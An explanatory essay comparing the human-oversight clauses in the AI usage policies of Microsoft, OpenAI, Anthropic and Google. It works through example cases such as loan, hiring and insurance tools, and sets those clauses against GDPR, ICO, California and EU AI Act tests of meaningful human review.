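# Human oversight requirements in AI providers' codes of conduct

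## Provider codes of conduct and the developers they bind

Companies that sell access to generative AI models (software that produces text, images or computer code on request) publish rules, here called codes, for the people and businesses that use the models. Microsoft has a code of conduct, OpenAI and Anthropic have usage policies, and Google has a prohibited use policy. Most of each code bans uses such as fraud, malware and the sexual exploitation of children. A smaller part deals with human oversight, meaning that people watch, check, correct or stop an AI application. All four companies require oversight, in different words, when an application helps decide matters such as credit, employment or medical care.

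The provider is the company that offers the model and writes the code of conduct. The developer is the business or person that builds an application on the model and must accept the code to do so. The developer must arrange human oversight, so the provider is making a rule about work done outside its own company.

### A loan tool, step by step

A lender might want software to help with loan applications but have no model of its own. It can pay a provider to use one through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's and receive answers. The lender's programmers write the tool that uses this connection.

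When a loan application comes in, the tool collects the payslips, bank statements and credit report. It adds instructions that the programmers wrote in advance, with the lender's criteria and the form the answer should take, and sends everything to the provider's computers. The model recommends approving or refusing the loan and gives some reasons. The provider's part ends when the API returns this answer to the lender.

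What happens next depends on the lender. The tool may show the recommendation to a loan officer, who reads the file and decides, or it may send the applicant a refusal within a minute without anyone reviewing it. The text sent through the API can be identical in both cases. An oversight clause concerns how the recommendation is used after the provider's work is done.

### Who has a contract with whom

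In the simplest arrangement the provider has one contract, and it is with the lender. The lender's loan officer is the end user, the person who operates the application, and she follows whatever instructions her employer gives her. The applicant is the affected person: the decision concerns him, though he never touches the tool. He deals only with the lender. He has accepted no code and has no contract with the provider, and he may never learn whose model read his bank statements. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for instance, the lender must tell him that AI played a part in the decision, but it need not name the company or the model. (If the lender put a chatbot on its website and he typed questions into it, he would be an end user as well.)

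Often the chain is longer, as when a software firm builds the loan tool and sells it to fifty lenders. The firm is then the developer, and the provider may have no contract with any of the lenders. Providers' terms allow for such arrangements. Under terms published by the reseller Carahsoft, Anthropic lets customers use its services to power products for their own customers and end users. Microsoft forbids customers to resell its Azure cloud services but lets them build a "Customer Solution" on Azure and open it to third parties.

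In both arrangements the provider makes its direct customer responsible for the people further down the chain. Microsoft requires its Azure customers to ensure that third parties comply with the terms, and a customer agreement on a British government website likewise makes the customer responsible to Microsoft for any use by end users that breaks the agreement. An older set of Anthropic's commercial terms asked for somewhat less, requiring only that the customer use "reasonable efforts" to keep its own customers and end users within the policy. This matters for the loan tool because the lender, which employs the loan officers, is the one that can arrange oversight, but it has that duty only if the software firm passes it on in their contract.

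A developer can also get a provider's model through a cloud company. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cover the use of its Claude models on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, platforms that Amazon and Google host and manage. A lender that uses Claude through Vertex still has an agreement with Anthropic itself, under the terms that Anthropic (2024) wrote for Vertex customers. The *Service Specific Terms* also oblige the lender to respect the cloud company's policies and agreements, so it has two sets of obligations for one model.

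OpenAI is stricter with intermediaries. Its *Usage policies* (2026) require a business to obtain OpenAI's review and approval before giving third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. This requirement does not cover an application that only uses a model for its own features, such as the loan tool.

### How a code becomes part of the contract

Microsoft's documents show how this works. Suppose the lender uses a model on Azure. It enters into a customer agreement, which for a European lender with a volume licence is with Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, according to Microsoft's *Cloud Compendium* (2025). The agreement refers to Microsoft's *Product Terms*, a public set of licence conditions for the company's products. In the chapter *For Online Services*, under the heading of responsible use of AI services, Microsoft requires the customer to follow both an Acceptable Use Policy, printed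 in the same chapter, and the code, which is linked.

The link leads to Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, which sets out what customers must do "in good faith". The link makes the code part of the lender's contract, which lawyers call incorporation by reference, so the lender owes a duty of human oversight even if nothing it signed contains those words.

The technique also lets the rules change after the lender has agreed to them. Microsoft applies the Product Terms in force at purchase or renewal for the length of the subscription, although a pay-as-you-go Azure subscription renews every billing period. By contrast, Microsoft holds customers to the most current version of the code, which it may update from time to time. A compliance officer who printed the code on the day of signing could be working from an outdated text a year later. Microsoft's wording does not settle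 how a code that can change fits into a contract with fixed terms, which is a question for contract law.

The code has changed less than the terms around it. Version 1.0, of 26 February 2025, merged three earlier codes, for generative AI, face recognition and speech. Version 2.0 followed on 1 April 2025 with a section on autonomous systems, and it is still the latest entry in the document history. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists four amendments to the terms' clause on responsible use over the twelve months to mid-November 2026. Most tidied the wording. The May 2026 amendment dealt with automated classifiers, which sort customers' traffic and look for breaches. Developers need to follow both the code and the terms to know their duties.

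Anthropic does the same. Its archived commercial terms incorporate its Usage Policy by reference and allow Anthropic to update it. A later contract for schools, Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, binds customers and their users to the Usage Policy by name. OpenAI states that anyone using its services must follow its policies. It added its latest changes to the changelog on 21 October 2026, and they took effect thirty days later.

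### The four codes

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the shortest of the four and the oldest still in use. OpenAI and Anthropic introduced theirs in autumn 2026. The date for Anthropic's policy comes from a third-party summary, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

| Provider | Title | Date in force | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, version 2.0 | 1 April 2025 (date of version) | All customers of Microsoft AI Services; the usage restrictions also cover users and applications |
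| OpenAI | Usage policies | 20 November 2026 | Anyone who uses OpenAI's services |
| Anthropic | Usage Policy | 12 November 2026 | Anyone who submits inputs, including developers, customers of cloud companies and resellers, and end users |
| Google | Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy | 17 December 2024 (last modified) | Anyone who uses generative AI in Google products that refer to the policy |

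Developers on cloud platforms can easily miss a difference in the last column. Anthropic's code comes with the model, so a lender that uses Claude is bound by it whichever cloud company provides access. Microsoft's comes with the platform. When Microsoft revised its Azure terms in June 2026, it added that models from other companies, which it classes as "Non-Microsoft Products", still fall under its code. Google's depends on the product, so the lender has to check whether the terms of the particular Google service refer to the policy. Two codes can therefore apply to one loan tool, and if their oversight clauses differ, the lender has to satisfy the stricter one.

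### Forms of oversight

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect. In the lender's case, the loan officer opens each file, sees the tool's recommendation and decides before the letter goes out. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The tool sends the letters while a supervisor monitors the figures and switches it off if, for example, refusals double within a few days.

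An officer in the loop can catch a single bad refusal before the applicant hears of it. A supervisor on the loop is more likely to notice a pattern of bad refusals, and by then some applicants have been told and the lender has to go back and correct those decisions. Supervision on the loop is cheaper, though, because one supervisor can cover thousands of files.

The providers do not all ask for the same form. Consider the lender whose tool mails refusals by itself under a supervisor's eye:

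- Anthropic rules this out. It names the approval and denial of loans among its high-risk uses, and for these it requires a "qualified human-in-the-loop": someone with suitable training or experience who reviews the recommendation before the lender acts on it, and who has the authority to change it.
- OpenAI bans the automation of high-stakes actions "without human review", and credit is on its list of areas. It does not spell out when the review must take place. Still, a lender whose staff never look at individual refusals would struggle to call that review.
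- Google asks for "human supervision" of automated decisions that do material harm to individual rights in fields such as finance. A supervisor at a screen might well be enough.
- Microsoft requires "appropriate human oversight" of applications that may have a consequential impact on someone's financial position, and leaves it to the developer, at least at first, to judge what is appropriate. Its section on autonomous systems describes a human on the loop almost exactly, with controls that let people monitor the system's decisions, detect anomalies and intervene. But a developer that meets that section must still meet the rest of the code.

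The same tool could therefore breach one code and arguably satisfy another. The exact scope of each clause needs longer discussion, as does the quality of the review, since an officer who approves four hundred recommendations an hour provides only nominal oversight.

The lender may not do what it has promised, which raises the separate issues of verification and enforcement. Verification means finding out whether the required oversight exists and works. Enforcement is what the provider does, or can have a court do, once it believes that a developer is in breach. The Product Terms provide for some of both. Microsoft may run automated classifiers on its AI services to detect violations, which is a form of verification. It may also limit a customer's access if it has a "reasonable basis to believe" that the customer has broken the code, which is enforcement.

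The power to cut off access is considerable, but Microsoft can't use it until it has grounds for that belief. In the loan example, those grounds would have to come from the lender's side of the API, where the letters are sent. A provider can ask for information, and Anthropic's older commercial terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests in support of its policy, but the answer comes from the developer whose conduct is in doubt.

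### Why providers make developers responsible

Microsoft gives the fullest account of its reasons, in what it calls a shared responsibility model. Its *Artificial Intelligence overview* divides the work according to who runs each part of the system. With a ready-made product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside its office programs, Microsoft operates all the software. With a platform such as Azure AI, the customer designs the application by choosing the model, writing the prompts and connecting the tool to its business systems, and is therefore responsible for those choices.

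This argument is about control, and it is largely right for the loan tool. Only the lender can hire officers who understand credit, give them enough time for each file and let them overrule the tool. Microsoft adds a related point about foresight in the Product Terms: customers put general-purpose technology to new uses, so each customer must consider whether its own use is safe.

OpenAI puts more weight on freedom, wanting users to have as much control as possible over how they use its tools. It treats responsible use as a shared priority and warns that its rules do not replace legal requirements or professional duties. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use*, a guide for ChatGPT users, says a person should check the output because models sometimes produce incorrect information and people may apply it without care. This is a good reason for someone to check, but it does not by itself explain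 why that person should work for the developer. Anthropic instead reasons that these uses can affect an individual's health, legal rights, finances or home, so a qualified person must remain accountable for what the user of the model delivers or decides.

A weakness of the control argument is that, although the lender controls the office, the provider trained or selected the model and tested it, so it usually knows more about where the model goes wrong. Officers who check the tool's recommendations need some of that knowledge. Microsoft accepts part of the burden by undertaking to supply documentation on how its AI services behave and what their limits are. The division of responsibility also means that the developer pays the staff who review loan files, a commercial consideration that is not among the stated reasons.

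The duty to check remains even when Microsoft runs everything. Under the same model, a lender that builds no tool and only lets its officers paste loan files into Copilot is still responsible for making sure people review the outputs and use them properly.

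## Which applications need human oversight under the codes

The loan tool is an easy case because all four providers mention credit or finance in their oversight clauses. Other applications are harder to classify. A program that ranks job applicants leaves the final choice to a recruiter, and a chatbot that answers a tenant's questions makes no decisions, yet both can seriously harm people. Whether their developers must arrange human oversight depends on how each provider words the conditions for requiring it.

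### The four triggers

Microsoft prohibits an application from making decisions or taking actions without appropriate oversight if it "may have a consequential impact" on anyone's legal or financial position, life opportunities, employment opportunities or human rights, or if it may result in physical or psychological harm. Microsoft doesn't list industries, so developers have to consider how their application could affect people. The test applies to the whole application. A claims tool that mostly pays small sums still meets it if the tool can also refuse a large claim. An earlier part of the code requires appropriate human oversight of every application that customers build on Microsoft's AI services, even a recipe generator. In practice, customers therefore have to decide how much oversight to provide.

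Google requires human oversight when an application makes an automated decision, the decision has a "material detrimental impact on individual rights", and it falls in a high-risk domain. Google gives seven examples of these domains, including employment, housing and social welfare. "Rights" is narrower than Microsoft's "opportunities". For example, a job applicant has no right to an interview, though many countries give her a right to equal treatment. Google can make exceptions where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm.

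OpenAI considers both an action's effect and its field. It bans high-stakes actions without human review, including any step that materially affects someone's important interests, such as their safety, rights or use of essential services. The policy lists twelve areas, from critical infrastructure to migration, but introduces them with "such as", so an area missing from the list may still count.

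Under a separate OpenAI rule, anyone who builds or offers a tool that gives other people tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence must have "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Which tools this covers depends on local law. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a client note from the law firm Baker Donelson, gives the example of Illinois, which in 2025 prohibited therapy through AI unless a licensed professional delivers it. A therapy chatbot there clearly needs a professional, but elsewhere the developer may first have to find out whether the chatbot's conversations legally count as therapy.

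Anthropic's text is the longest and most specific. It lists eleven areas and names activities under each: legal advice, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication. Employment includes hiring and setting a worker's shifts, and education includes grading an exam that determines graduation, unless the exam is multiple-choice. Machinery has a separate list.

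A recommendation in one of these areas is enough to trigger the duty, even if a person makes the final decision, because Anthropic requires that person's review. Google's clause covers automated decisions, so it may not apply when a person decides. In that case, Google sets no standard for how carefully that person reads the file.

Anthropic excludes some uses from the list. Developers do not need human review when the model provides general information, produces internal research or summaries that are not themselves the final recommendation, or explains a decision that a qualified person has already given. They also do not need it when the model carries out a decision that a person has made or applies a fixed rule without exercising judgement about the individual.

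A further exception covers only four kinds of decisions that are "wholly favorable" to the individual: paying an insurance claim, approving cover for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service or programme, and granting or continuing a public benefit or service. It does not cover loan approvals. The policy gives no reason, but an unaffordable loan may hurt the borrower more than a refusal would.

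Anthropic doesn't present its eleven areas as examples, and some serious decisions fall outside them. Suppose an online marketplace uses a model to expel small traders. The traders are neither the marketplace's workers nor its borrowers, so the expulsions seem to fall under none of the areas, but under Microsoft's test the loss of income is enough to require oversight. Criminal justice is also off Anthropic's list, because Anthropic prohibits the use of its models to make or suggest decisions there. A parole board therefore can't use Claude to recommend releases, however carefully its members check each recommendation. OpenAI permits law enforcement uses that it has approved in advance, but still requires human judgement over the high-stakes decisions.

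### How the scope changed

OpenAI's February 2023 policy mentioned human review only for tailored legal and financial advice, which a qualified person had to review. It banned some related uses outright, including "high risk government decision-making" and telling someone that they have a certain health condition.

By 29 October 2025, OpenAI had a general clause that barred automating "high-stakes decisions" without human review in thirteen areas, including employment, housing and insurance. At the same time, OpenAI loosened its rule on advice. It allowed medical advice if a licensed professional was involved, and for legal advice it required "appropriate involvement" instead of a qualified person's review of the information.

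Lawyers saw the advice rule mainly as protection for OpenAI. Baker Donelson called the revisions an attempt to limit liability and noted that people could still ask the model legal and medical questions. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes the rule as moving the burden onto users. The 2025 wording left it unclear whether a tenant who asked ChatGPT about her own eviction was breaking the policy. The November 2026 text clears this up by applying to people who build or offer tools that advise others.

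The November 2026 version also replaced "decisions" with "actions", which OpenAI uses to include transactions and submissions. The clause now covers a tool that files court papers or moves a pensioner's savings, even if nobody would call the filing a decision. OpenAI's changelog describes this as clarifying the requirements for high-stakes uses, which understates the change. The list of areas shrank from thirteen to twelve only because OpenAI merged law enforcement with national security, in an entry that now also includes intelligence.

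In a June reply to the human rights organisation Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its policies had "long prohibited" automating high-stakes decisions in domains like national security without appropriate human review. The 2023 ban on high-risk government decision-making supports the claim about prohibition, but it supports the part about review less well because it did not mention review. OpenAI's wording has also varied between documents. *Using Operator in line with our policies*, which sets rules for users of its ChatGPT agent, names many of the same domains but uses the term "human involvement".

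In March 2023, Google barred automated decisions in domains that affect people's rights or well-being, with the same seven examples as today and no exception for human supervision. The clause was in a list of ways to produce content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead", so a lender with an honest loan tool could have argued that it did not apply. The December 2024 version lists the clause under dangerous and illegal activities and bars only decisions that have a detrimental impact and are made without human supervision. Favourable decisions are therefore no longer covered. The exception for supervised decisions may be a smaller change than it looks, since such decisions were perhaps never "automated" in the 2023 sense.

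Anthropic's scope has both widened and narrowed. Anthropic introduced the high-risk requirements in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), explaining that some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and need specialised expertise. The text that took effect that June had seven broad areas, which covered any integration "related to" matters such as legal interpretation or loan approvals. Anthropic required review of advice and decisions that reached consumers or the general public, and of decisions about an individual, but only encouraged it for other content.

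Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) then limited the requirements, from 15 September 2025, to "consumer-facing" outputs and exempted interactions between businesses. The revised policy could be read either way on recruitment software. Only the employer sees a ranking of CVs, which suggests that the requirements did not apply. But the review clause, as ConductAtlas quotes it, still covered "subjective decision-making directly affecting individuals or consumers", and a rejected applicant is directly affected. Baker Donelson thought that OpenAI's October 2025 rule on advice mirrored this revision. Both demand professional oversight, but Anthropic had done so since 2024, and its 2025 revision narrowed that demand.

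The November 2026 text drops the consumer-facing limit. The requirements now apply to "anyone who uses our products to make a High-risk AI Recommendation", so they cover an employer that ranks applicants for its own use. Anthropic now uses the term "consumer-facing" only in its rules requiring chatbots and agents to disclose that they are AI.

In the summary that opens its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic presents this change as an effort to "clarify our requirements for high-risk use cases in areas like health and finance". The summary gives no reason for dropping a limit that Anthropic had announced less than fourteen months earlier. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, reports Anthropic's position that most of the new text reflects what it already enforced. That may be so, but a developer who relied on the 2025 announcement had Anthropic's written statement that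 business-to-business uses were exempt. Cornelißen also points out that once a rule is explicit, a product team's customers and its own legal department can hold the team to it.

In other respects the new text is narrower. It replaces the phrase "related to" with lists of particular activities, and its exclusions take much office work out of scope. Journalism is no longer on the high-risk list, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* on the day the policy took effect. In 2024 Anthropic required a qualified professional to review articles before a system published them automatically. This part of the policy now allows a news site to publish without an editor's review, although the bans on disinformation and fake outlets still apply.

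### Four cases

The table shows how the current clauses apply to four situations, with the insurance claim split in two. Several of the answers depend on interpretation.

| Situation | Microsoft | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter reads the top ten of 500 ranked CVs | Oversight required | Review probably required | Doubtful | Review required for all 500 |
| A tool pays an insurance claim in full | Oversight required, perhaps light | Review required if the payment is high-stakes | No duty | No review required |
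| A tool pays part of the claim | Oversight required | Review required if the payment is high-stakes | Supervision probably required | Review required |
| A chatbot advises one tenant on an eviction | At least the general duty | Licensed professional required if the advice needs a licence | No duty | Review required before the tenant receives the advice |
| A model drafts a refusal letter after a person has decided | General duty only | Probably no further review | No duty | No review required |

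The recruiter may read her ten CVs carefully, but nobody has read the other 490. Anthropic names "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates", so the ranking is itself a high-risk recommendation. Each of the 490 people is the subject of a decision, and nobody has reviewed the recommendation about them. The employer could argue only weakly, then, that the ranked list is one recommendation and that the recruiter reviewed it. The exclusion for fixed rules offers a better defence. For example, if a hospital's tool only removes applicants without a nursing registration, the decision doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

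Under OpenAI's older wording, the employer could have argued that the only decision was whom to interview, and that a human made it. That argument is harder to make now that OpenAI also covers "other steps" with a material effect. Microsoft names employment opportunities, so its clause clearly covers the tool, but the recruiter might meet the requirement for appropriate oversight by also reading a random sample of low-ranked CVs. Under Google's clause, the 490 applicants would have to show that the ranking affected their rights, which is easiest if it discriminates.

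Suppose a homeowner makes a £2,000 insurance claim for water damage. If the tool pays the full £2,000 at once, Anthropic's exception applies, provided the law allows it. The exception removes only the review requirement, so as the policy is worded, the insurer must still tell her that it used AI. If the tool recommends £1,400, a qualified person must review the recommendation first, because Anthropic does not count a reduced amount as wholly favourable.

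The case is less clear if her policy has an excess of £250, the part of any loss she bears herself, and the tool pays £1,750. She has received everything her contract entitles her to, but less than she claimed, and Anthropic doesn't define the baseline for measuring a reduction. The insurer could treat the subtraction as a fixed formula, but not if the model has also estimated the damage.

OpenAI makes no exception for decisions that benefit the person affected. A payment can "materially affect" someone's interests, and OpenAI lists both insurance and transactions. On a literal reading, an insurer that pays large claims automatically would therefore be in breach, although it could argue that £2,000 is too little to be high-stakes. Microsoft's test also covers both good and bad effects, while Google's covers only "detrimental" ones.

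The codes differ most on the case of a tenant who tells a housing charity's chatbot that she has paid late twice and that her notice is dated 3 March, and asks whether she has to leave. If the chatbot explains the law on notice periods, Anthropic treats the answer as general information. Once it applies the law to her dates and payments, it is advising her on her legal rights, and a qualified person must review the advice before she gets it. A chatbot that replies within seconds can hardly meet that requirement, so the charity would have to hold back such answers until an adviser had reviewed them.

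OpenAI's rule is more flexible, because a lawyer's "appropriate involvement" could mean designing the questions and checking samples of the answers. If the chatbot also files the tenant's defence with the court, the clause on high-stakes actions also applies. Google's oversight clause does not cover the chatbot, because it makes no decision, though a separate rule forbids misleading claims of legal expertise intended to deceive. Under Microsoft's code, it is debatable whether an answer is an "action", but the general duty to oversee every application applies either way.

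A company can end up running an application that needs human oversight without meaning to. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the new Anthropic policy, warns that a business with a customer-facing chatbot may be exposed to the behaviour of its users. For example, a landlord's repairs chatbot is giving legal advice if it answers a tenant's question about her eviction.

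The refusal letter is the simplest of the four. If a housing officer has read the application and turned it down, the model that drafts the letter is carrying out a human decision. Anthropic's exclusion for explaining a decision doesn't cover additional high-risk recommendations, such as new legal advice about whether an appeal would succeed. If the officer rejected the applicant because the model had suggested it, the developer needed a review at that earlier stage, and the letter's exclusion doesn't make up for the missing review.

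### What a broad or narrow trigger costs

At three minutes a CV, the recruiter needs half an hour to read ten and 25 hours to read all 500. An employer facing the longer task may give up the ranking tool, or keep it and have someone click through the files without reading them properly. It may also switch to a fixed rule, such as rejecting everyone with less than five years' experience. Anthropic's requirement doesn't cover such a rule, which could treat applicants worse than the model did.

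Affected people also bear some of the burden. The homeowner with a valid claim would have to wait for a reviewer before getting her money, but Anthropic's exception spares her that. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may get only general information from the charity's chatbot. If she asks ChatGPT directly instead, OpenAI's rule for people who build tools doesn't require her to find a lawyer first, and she may then have no professional involved.

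A narrow requirement for human review misses cases where a model influences a decision without recommending one. A loan officer may rely on a model's summary that omits the applicant's recent pay rise. Anthropic's policy does not require review of the summary because it is internal analysis, and the officer may refuse the loan without ever learning of the pay rise. Favourable decisions can also be wrong, and a person who receives a benefit by mistake may have to repay it after spending the money.

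Microsoft's open test catches more of these cases but gives developers less certainty. A developer can quickly compare its product with Anthropic's list, but under Microsoft's code it has to decide for itself what counts as consequential, and Microsoft may later disagree. Some developers are subject to both codes. Anthropic doesn't require an insurer that uses Claude through Microsoft's platform to review full payments, but the insurer must still work out what oversight Microsoft would consider appropriate for them, perhaps a monthly check on a sample.

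## What makes human oversight meaningful

A lender that knows a code covers its loan tool still has to decide how much human checking is enough, and none of the four codes fully settles this. European data protection authorities have worked on this question for longer, because much of the law they apply to automated decisions depends on whether a person really took part.

### The wording of the codes

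Microsoft doesn't define the three adjectives it uses for human oversight and control. It requires "appropriate human oversight" for every application, which should let customers find and correct undesirable behaviour. Customers must add further safeguards to suit their use, "including meaningful human oversight", and those who build autonomous systems must provide "adequate human user controls". A lender can't tell whether meaningful oversight demands more than appropriate oversight or whether the drafters just varied the word. The stated purpose helps a little because it rules out oversight that could never reveal a fault in the tool. But a monthly audit could reveal a fault too late to help applicants the lender had already refused.

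The word "meaningful" used to be more prominent. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, one of the codes that the present one replaced, listed meaningful human oversight first among its required measures, though developers had to take these measures only "as appropriate for the application and circumstances". Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API*, which covered face recognition, contained the same requirement without that qualification. The unqualified requirement was gone by version 2.0 of the merged code. Developers of face recognition tools must still arrange appropriate oversight, but they now have more room to argue about what "meaningful" adds.

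Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, from 2023, barred certain automated decisions without "appropriate human supervision", but in its current policy Google asks only for "human supervision". OpenAI's policy uses the phrase "human review", to which OpenAI added "appropriate" in its letter to Amnesty. An officer who glances at a screen and clicks might satisfy the policy if it is read literally. In the letter, OpenAI seems to expect more than that but does not explain what.

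Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" the AI's recommendation. The reviewer needs suitable training or experience, the authority to change the result, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. She remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of the lender's decision. For the loan tool, this means an experienced credit officer who can approve an application that the tool would refuse. A call-centre worker who only forwards the tool's letters would not qualify.

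Anthropic does not define "meaningfully". Its policy does not specify what a lender's officer must read or how long she should spend on it. A well-trained officer with full authority but less than a minute for each file meets every part of the definition that Anthropic spells out, so the lender has to guess whether her review is meaningful.

### The test in European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out that Article 22 allows such decisions only where they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The article does not apply if a human really takes part in the decision. This gives companies a reason to put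 a person somewhere in the process, so regulators have reason to ask what that person does.

The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, addressed meaningful human oversight in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which its successor, the European Data Protection Board, has endorsed. According to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added. A company whose employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles is still subject to Article 22 of the GDPR, according to *WP29 releases guidelines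 on profiling under the GDPR* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The EU's Court of Justice made the test harder to avoid in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, which concerned a German credit bureau. Rijo explains that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Similarly, if officers nearly always follow the loan tool's score, an officer's signature on the refusal may not be enough, since the score may have been the real decision.

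In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 of the GDPR and its rules on informing people. Uber's systems had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or after low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The incidents dated from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has appealed. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports Uber's reply that its policies include human reviews. Both positions could be partly true, because a company may automate the original deactivation and have a person review it only after the driver complains. Under the GDPR, a person's involvement in the original decision keeps it from being solely automated, while a right to human intervention afterwards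 is one of the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

### Britain, California and the EU AI Act

Under a provision of Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, interprets this phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM). For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO says, a reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect it, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. She also needs enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should take the relevant data into account.

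The ICO wants the reviewer to apply these criteria every time she makes a decision about a person. It rejects ad hoc spot checks because they would leave decisions about some people unchecked. This is stricter than what Microsoft might accept from the recruiter who reads a random sample of low-ranked CVs. The ICO also asks organisations to record how the reviewer was involved.

The ICO does not count designing a system as meaningful human involvement, however carefully the lender's programmers chose the criteria, because design happens long before any decision about a particular applicant. Typing an applicant's details into the tool doesn't count either. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO says this involves no meaningful human involvement. It does count another example, in which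 a manager reviews clocking-in data before deciding to warn an employee about lateness.

The guidance may still change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and in August Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) described the text as not yet final. A statutory code of practice is to follow, and courts will have to take it into account.

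California has a similar test. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside the rules, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Even a senior credit officer would fail the second requirement if she saw only the score.

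Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 requires the makers of those systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act calls these makers "providers". For the loan tool, the provider would normally be the software firm or the lender, not the company behind the model. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

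The British and Californian tests, like Article 22, mainly determine which rules apply. A British lender with no meaningful human involvement may still operate lawfully if it provides the required safeguards and observes the limits on sensitive data. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) reads the ICO's draft as enabling automated decisions by organisations that can demonstrate compliance. The same lender would still breach Anthropic's policy. The legal tests therefore help interpret "meaningful" in a code, but passing or failing one does not by itself determine whether the lender has complied with the code.

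### Two philosophical accounts

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) start from the view that oversight is meant to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if she has enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

For a loan officer, causal power means being able to stop a refusal letter from going out. Access to knowledge covers both the information in the file and her understanding of it. Self-control means being able to act on her own judgement, which fatigue or constant pressure may prevent. An officer who can do the job well but only wants to clear her queue lacks fitting intentions. The legal tests deal mostly with power and knowledge, and only a little with self-control and intentions.

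Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, and that she is effective if she also has fitting intentions. So a lender can't make an officer responsible just by putting her name on the decision. If she had no access to the payslips, she lacked a condition that both responsibility and effectiveness require.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), a philosophical paper that grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, gives a broader account with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts of its surroundings. For example, if the lender has good reason to disregard a temporary fall in income, the system's results should depend on whether an applicant's fall in income was temporary. The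 second, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

On this account, meaningful control does not require a person to approve each output, and such approval does not guarantee it. A well-designed tool with a good supervisor might satisfy both conditions, but the ICO does not count good design as human involvement in a decision. They disagree partly because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are concerned with control over a whole system, while the ICO is concerned with the treatment of each applicant. Good design may well protect applicants better than a hurried officer in ordinary cases, but someone has to look at the file when an applicant's circumstances are ones the designers never considered.

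### Six conditions for meaningful review

The legal tests and the philosophical accounts together suggest a working list. Meaningful review needs a reviewer who has:

- **competence**: she understands the field and the tool's typical mistakes;
- **information**: she sees the evidence behind the recommendation as well as the recommendation;
- **time**: she can examine that evidence before the decision takes effect;
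- **authority**: she can change the result without needing permission from someone who hasn't read the file;
- **independence**: she can form her own view, and her pay or standing does not depend on agreeing with the tool;
- **willingness to disagree**: she is prepared to reject a recommendation when the evidence is against it.

Most of the tests name the reviewer's competence and authority, but they are thin on the conditions that cost a developer most.

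| Condition | Anthropic | Article 29 Working Party | ICO draft | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Training or experience, plus any licence the law requires | Competence to change the decision | Suitable training and qualifications | Competence and training | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | Nothing specific | All relevant data | Relevant data and factors | Ability to interpret the output | Output and other relevant information |
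| Time | Review before use, no length | No length | Review before effect, no length | No length | No length |
| Authority | Can change the recommendation | Can change the decision | Can alter the decision | Can override or stop the system | Can make or change the decision |
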